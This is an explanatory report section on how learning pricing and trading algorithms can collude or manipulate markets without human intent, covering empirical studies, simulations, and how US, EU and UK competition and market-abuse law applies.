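Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had installed the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, since brands may help their stations pay for new technology.

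Stations without local competitors did not increase their margins. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov (2023) put the increase at almost 40 per cent compared with areas where no station had adopted it. Where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

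The first station to install the software gained no margin from it, so higher margins could explain why stations kept the software but not why the first one adopted it. The results suggest that if one of two adopters went back to setting prices by hand, both would lose the extra margin. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in an area had adopted. An owner who judged the software after six months would have seen no benefit from collusion, although the software might have saved staff time.

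Petrol stations can collude more easily than most bidders or traders. German stations must report price changes to a public database in real time, so software can detect a rival's price cut almost at once. Bids in ad auctions are sealed, and a trader usually sees only the combined effect of other firms' orders.

### Conditions that decide which agents survive

**The measure of success** can work against an owner's interests. Suppose one firm owned both agents in the opening example and gave more money to whichever earned more. It would favour the agent that made 35 units, even though that agent had reduced the firm's total profit by $175, and so it would select against restraint between its own agents. The firm could avoid this by testing the agents in separate markets or by measuring each one's effect on its total profit.

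**More rivals** make cheating more tempting. In the opening example, cheating raises a cartel member's profit for a round by at most 12.5 per cent when there are two firms. If ten firms shared the same market, a cheater could triple its profit. Calvano and colleagues' index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The agents still colluded when there were four, so a few rivals are not enough to make a market safe from collusion. Most ad auctions and heavily traded shares attract more than four bidders or traders, but only a handful may compete closely for a particular audience or kind of trade.

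**Easy entry** lets in agents with no share of the collusive profit to protect. If a third firm entered the two-firm cartel's market and the other two kept their output at 22.5 units, it would also make 22.5, and each firm would earn $506.25, half of what the original two earned before. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the index fell below 0.60 and punishments became mild. Anyone can open an advertising account, but a newcomer to high-frequency trading needs fast connections and skilled engineers. Collusion among the fastest traders would therefore be better protected from entry.

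**Who does the copying** may matter most where a few suppliers provide many of the agents. Google has a reason to reject a version of its bidding software that lets rivals hold bids down, while an advertising agency with two competing clients has a reason to keep such a version. Petrol stations may also share a supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but researchers did not observe which program each station used. Trading firms mostly write their own agents and can't see their rivals' profits, which makes both kinds of copying harder. But a vendor that sold trading software to several firms could compare their results, and might keep the version that earned them the highest combined profit.

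## What the law forbids when no one intended it

A penalty makes a collusive agent less profitable only if the law forbids what the agent did and somebody detects it. The average gain from illegal collusion is the extra profit minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

California raised its antitrust penalties in 2025. State enforcers can now seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, and companies face criminal fines of up to $6 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The table applies these maximums to a firm whose agent earns an extra $200,000 a year by colluding.

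| Legal position | Chance of a penalty each year | Average penalty | Average change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | None, even if everyone knows | $0 | +$200,000 |
| Illegal, $1 million | 10% | $100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Illegal, $1 million | 30% | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Illegal, $6 million | 10% | $600,000 | −$400,000 |

Collusive agents may spread even where collusion loses money on average. In the third row, 70% of colluding firms avoid a penalty in a given year and finish $200,000 ahead. If the agents are otherwise alike, an owner who copies the year's most profitable one will probably copy a colluder. A fine may also arrive years later and be paid from the legal department's budget, in which case it never appears in the trading desk's records.

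### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The main US law against collusion is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. It covers buyers who hold prices down, such as bidders for ads, as well as sellers who push them up. Plaintiffs have to show a "meeting of minds" or something similar, according to *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling about Atlantic City hotels by the Third Circuit federal appeals court.

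Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of an agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Similar prices alone are not enough, because competitors often respond to the same conditions in the same way. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

Suppose the shoe shop and the boot shop each install a bidding agent, and the agents learn to keep bids low because each retaliates against higher ones. The owners have never communicated and told their agents only to maximise profit, so it is hard to find an agreement between them. This might be so even if both owners noticed the pattern and liked it. Under *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a 2025 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, firms that knowingly watch and adapt to one another don't violate Section 1 unless they have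 agreed to do so.

EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping their online discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies took part if they knew about the message and did nothing to distance themselves from it.

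But EU law lets each firm adapt independently to its competitors' behaviour, so agents that only react to prices probably fall outside Article 101 too. An agent that messaged a rival's agent to propose a price could fall within it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm like an employee under the firm's control, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm.

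### Two rulings on the same software company

The leading US cases concern competitors that share pricing software. In *Gibson*, hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and their software supplier, Cendyn. The hotels had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2014. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, and they never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend another's prices. The Ninth Circuit held that independent decisions to buy the same pricing software did not restrain competition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

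In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed the Atlantic City case to proceed. The guests allege that each hotel supplied current, private prices and occupancy figures, and that Cendyn's software used all of this data to recommend rates to each hotel. They also allege that room rates rose even as occupancy fell. The court did not decide whether these allegations were true.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. It lists the hotels' 90 per cent acceptance of recommended prices among the facts that distinguish the two cases, but the Las Vegas guests had cited the same figure from Cendyn's marketing. The ruling therefore probably depended more on the pooled data, the alleged agreement among the hotels, and an allegation that the software scored hotels on how often they overrode it. The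 law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also sees an emerging consensus that these claims can survive if competitors' private data was pooled, and fail otherwise.

The table shows how this reasoning applies to the two shops' low bids. The last two answers are predictions, since neither ruling was about agents that learn to collude.

| Why the bids stay low | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| The owners agreed to bid low | Illegal, without further proof of harm |
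| Both shops follow a tool that pools their private data | A claim can probably proceed, but the plaintiffs must still prove an agreement |
| Each shop independently chose the same tool, which pools nothing | Probably lawful |
| Each shop's agent learned to retaliate | Probably lawful |
| The agents never learned that higher bids would pay | Probably lawful |

The law may therefore affect which methods of collusion survive. Owners have a reason to drop a shared tool that exposes them to lawsuits, but not to drop separate agents that reach the same prices by retaliating against each other.

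### RealPage and the rules for its data

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data through the software and to use it to align their rents. They settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV, a North Carolina television station, reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

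The settlement restricts what the software may do, regardless of anyone's intent. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) distinguishes between runtime, when the software recommends a rent, and training, when RealPage builds the underlying models. At runtime, the software may not use competing landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may use such data in training only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months.

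Similar terms could work for an advertising agency with competing clients. They would allow its bidding tool to learn from old auctions but not to use one client's current budget to set another client's bid.

Other RealPage cases have continued. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Several states maintain that the federal settlement does not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's case.

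### California's AB 325

AB 325, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm". The definition, quoted in the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, includes any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. An autobidder that serves rival advertisers and learns from their bids could plausibly fit this definition.

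Using such an algorithm is illegal only if its use is part of a contract or conspiracy that already violates California antitrust law, or if somebody coerces another person to adopt the recommended price. In the first case, plaintiffs still need to prove an agreement. The law does not define "coerces", as Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* points out, so courts will have to decide what it means.

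AB 325 makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But it does not affect a company that uses its own proprietary tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. AB 325 would therefore not cover two trading firms that each wrote their own learning agents, even if those agents colluded. New York and Connecticut also restrict pricing algorithms, but only in housing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026).

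### Spoofing and manipulation

In US futures markets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Intent matters because honest traders also cancel orders constantly, and a market maker that cancels a stale quote may send the same messages as a spoofer.

In the first criminal conviction under this law, prosecutors proved intent partly through the programmer who wrote the trading software. He testified that the trader, Michael Coscia, had asked for a program that would act like a decoy. An owner who tells a learning agent only to maximise profit leaves no such evidence. If the agent learns that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, prosecutors might have to show that the owner later saw the pattern and chose to keep the agent running. Other US manipulation rules also depend on the trader's state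 of mind, although some cover recklessness.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation depends more on the effect on the market. Orders can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly covers algorithmic strategies. Regulators can impose administrative penalties without proving that anyone meant to mislead, though criminal market abuse under EU rules requires intent. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

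This approach is better suited to the planning agents that pushed a share above its true value and sold it to momentum traders. It is less suited to speculators that collude by trading less. A small order based on accurate information doesn't obviously send a false signal, so neither competition law nor manipulation law clearly covers agents that each learned separately to trade less.

### Duties to test and monitor trading algorithms

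EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to keep the tests separate from live trading. The tests must check that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. Firms also need a way to cancel all their orders at once, automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, and alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. They must review their systems every year. Britain retained these duties, which apply to trading in financial instruments, not to ad auctions.

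These duties make a firm responsible for finding some problems it did not intend. But a firm normally tests its own agent without access to its rivals' agents, and collusion depends on how the agents respond to one another. The speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated needed millions of periods together to develop price triggers, so testing one of them alone could easily miss the collusion.

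The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that autonomous models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing about it. Goldstein argues that regulators have looked for communication or intent because people would struggle to sustain collusion without them, but learning agents may be able to.

### Judging results or code instead of intent

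A bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar would relax the agreement requirement by presuming an agreement when companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. The bill was with the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). California legislators considered going further by using AB 325 to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but they dropped the ban, perhaps because they feared discouraging innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). Neither proposal would cover separate agents that share no private data.

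A broader approach would judge conduct by its effect on prices. *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that two advocacy groups, the Open Markets Institute and the American Antitrust Institute, urged the Third Circuit to move in this direction. They warned that AI could otherwise help cartels avoid antitrust law by fixing prices without interacting. An effects test would also cover agents that keep prices high because they have learned badly.

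A test that infers collusion from low bids or small orders would flag many innocent firms if collusion is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs of competing agents collude, and the test flags 90 per cent of the colluding pairs and 5 per cent of the others. It flags 45 colluding pairs and about 48 innocent ones. Bidders in ad auctions may bid low because they have tight budgets or want a high return on spending, while informed traders keep their orders small to avoid moving the price against themselves. If regulators fined firms for low bids or small orders alone, owners would have reason to drop cautious agents as well as collusive ones.

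Brown asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. That is a stronger objection to punishing a firm for past behaviour than to making it change an agent that harms the market. Britain's competition authority can already investigate a whole market and order changes where some feature of it harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, raise the more practical problem that vague and inconsistent laws leave companies unsure how to use pricing software without risking penalties.

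Courts would also have to decide what a firm should do differently. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that ordering firms to ignore their competitors' likely reactions would require them to behave irrationally. Such an order is easier to write for software, because a regulator can specify what information an agent may use or how it may learn. In 2018, Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms with particular collusive properties, so the program itself would be the evidence. A regulator could also require domination-avoiding learners, which Nisan and Zerah proved can't sustain high prices in their pricing game. But a rule that stopped agents from considering future profit would also prevent useful planning, such as saving part of a budget for the evening.

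Some rules could do more harm than good. Collusion disappeared in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market when the agents could no longer see the previous price, but few people would want to ban traders from using public prices.

Auditing the code is harder still when the agent learns. A Q-learner's program contains no instruction to punish a rival, and the same program may compete or collude depending on its partner, its settings and how noisy the market is. A regulator could test copies of rival firms' agents together, as researchers do, by forcing one to deviate, but this would miss agents that had merely learned badly. The agents would also keep learning after the test, so one that passed might later collude.
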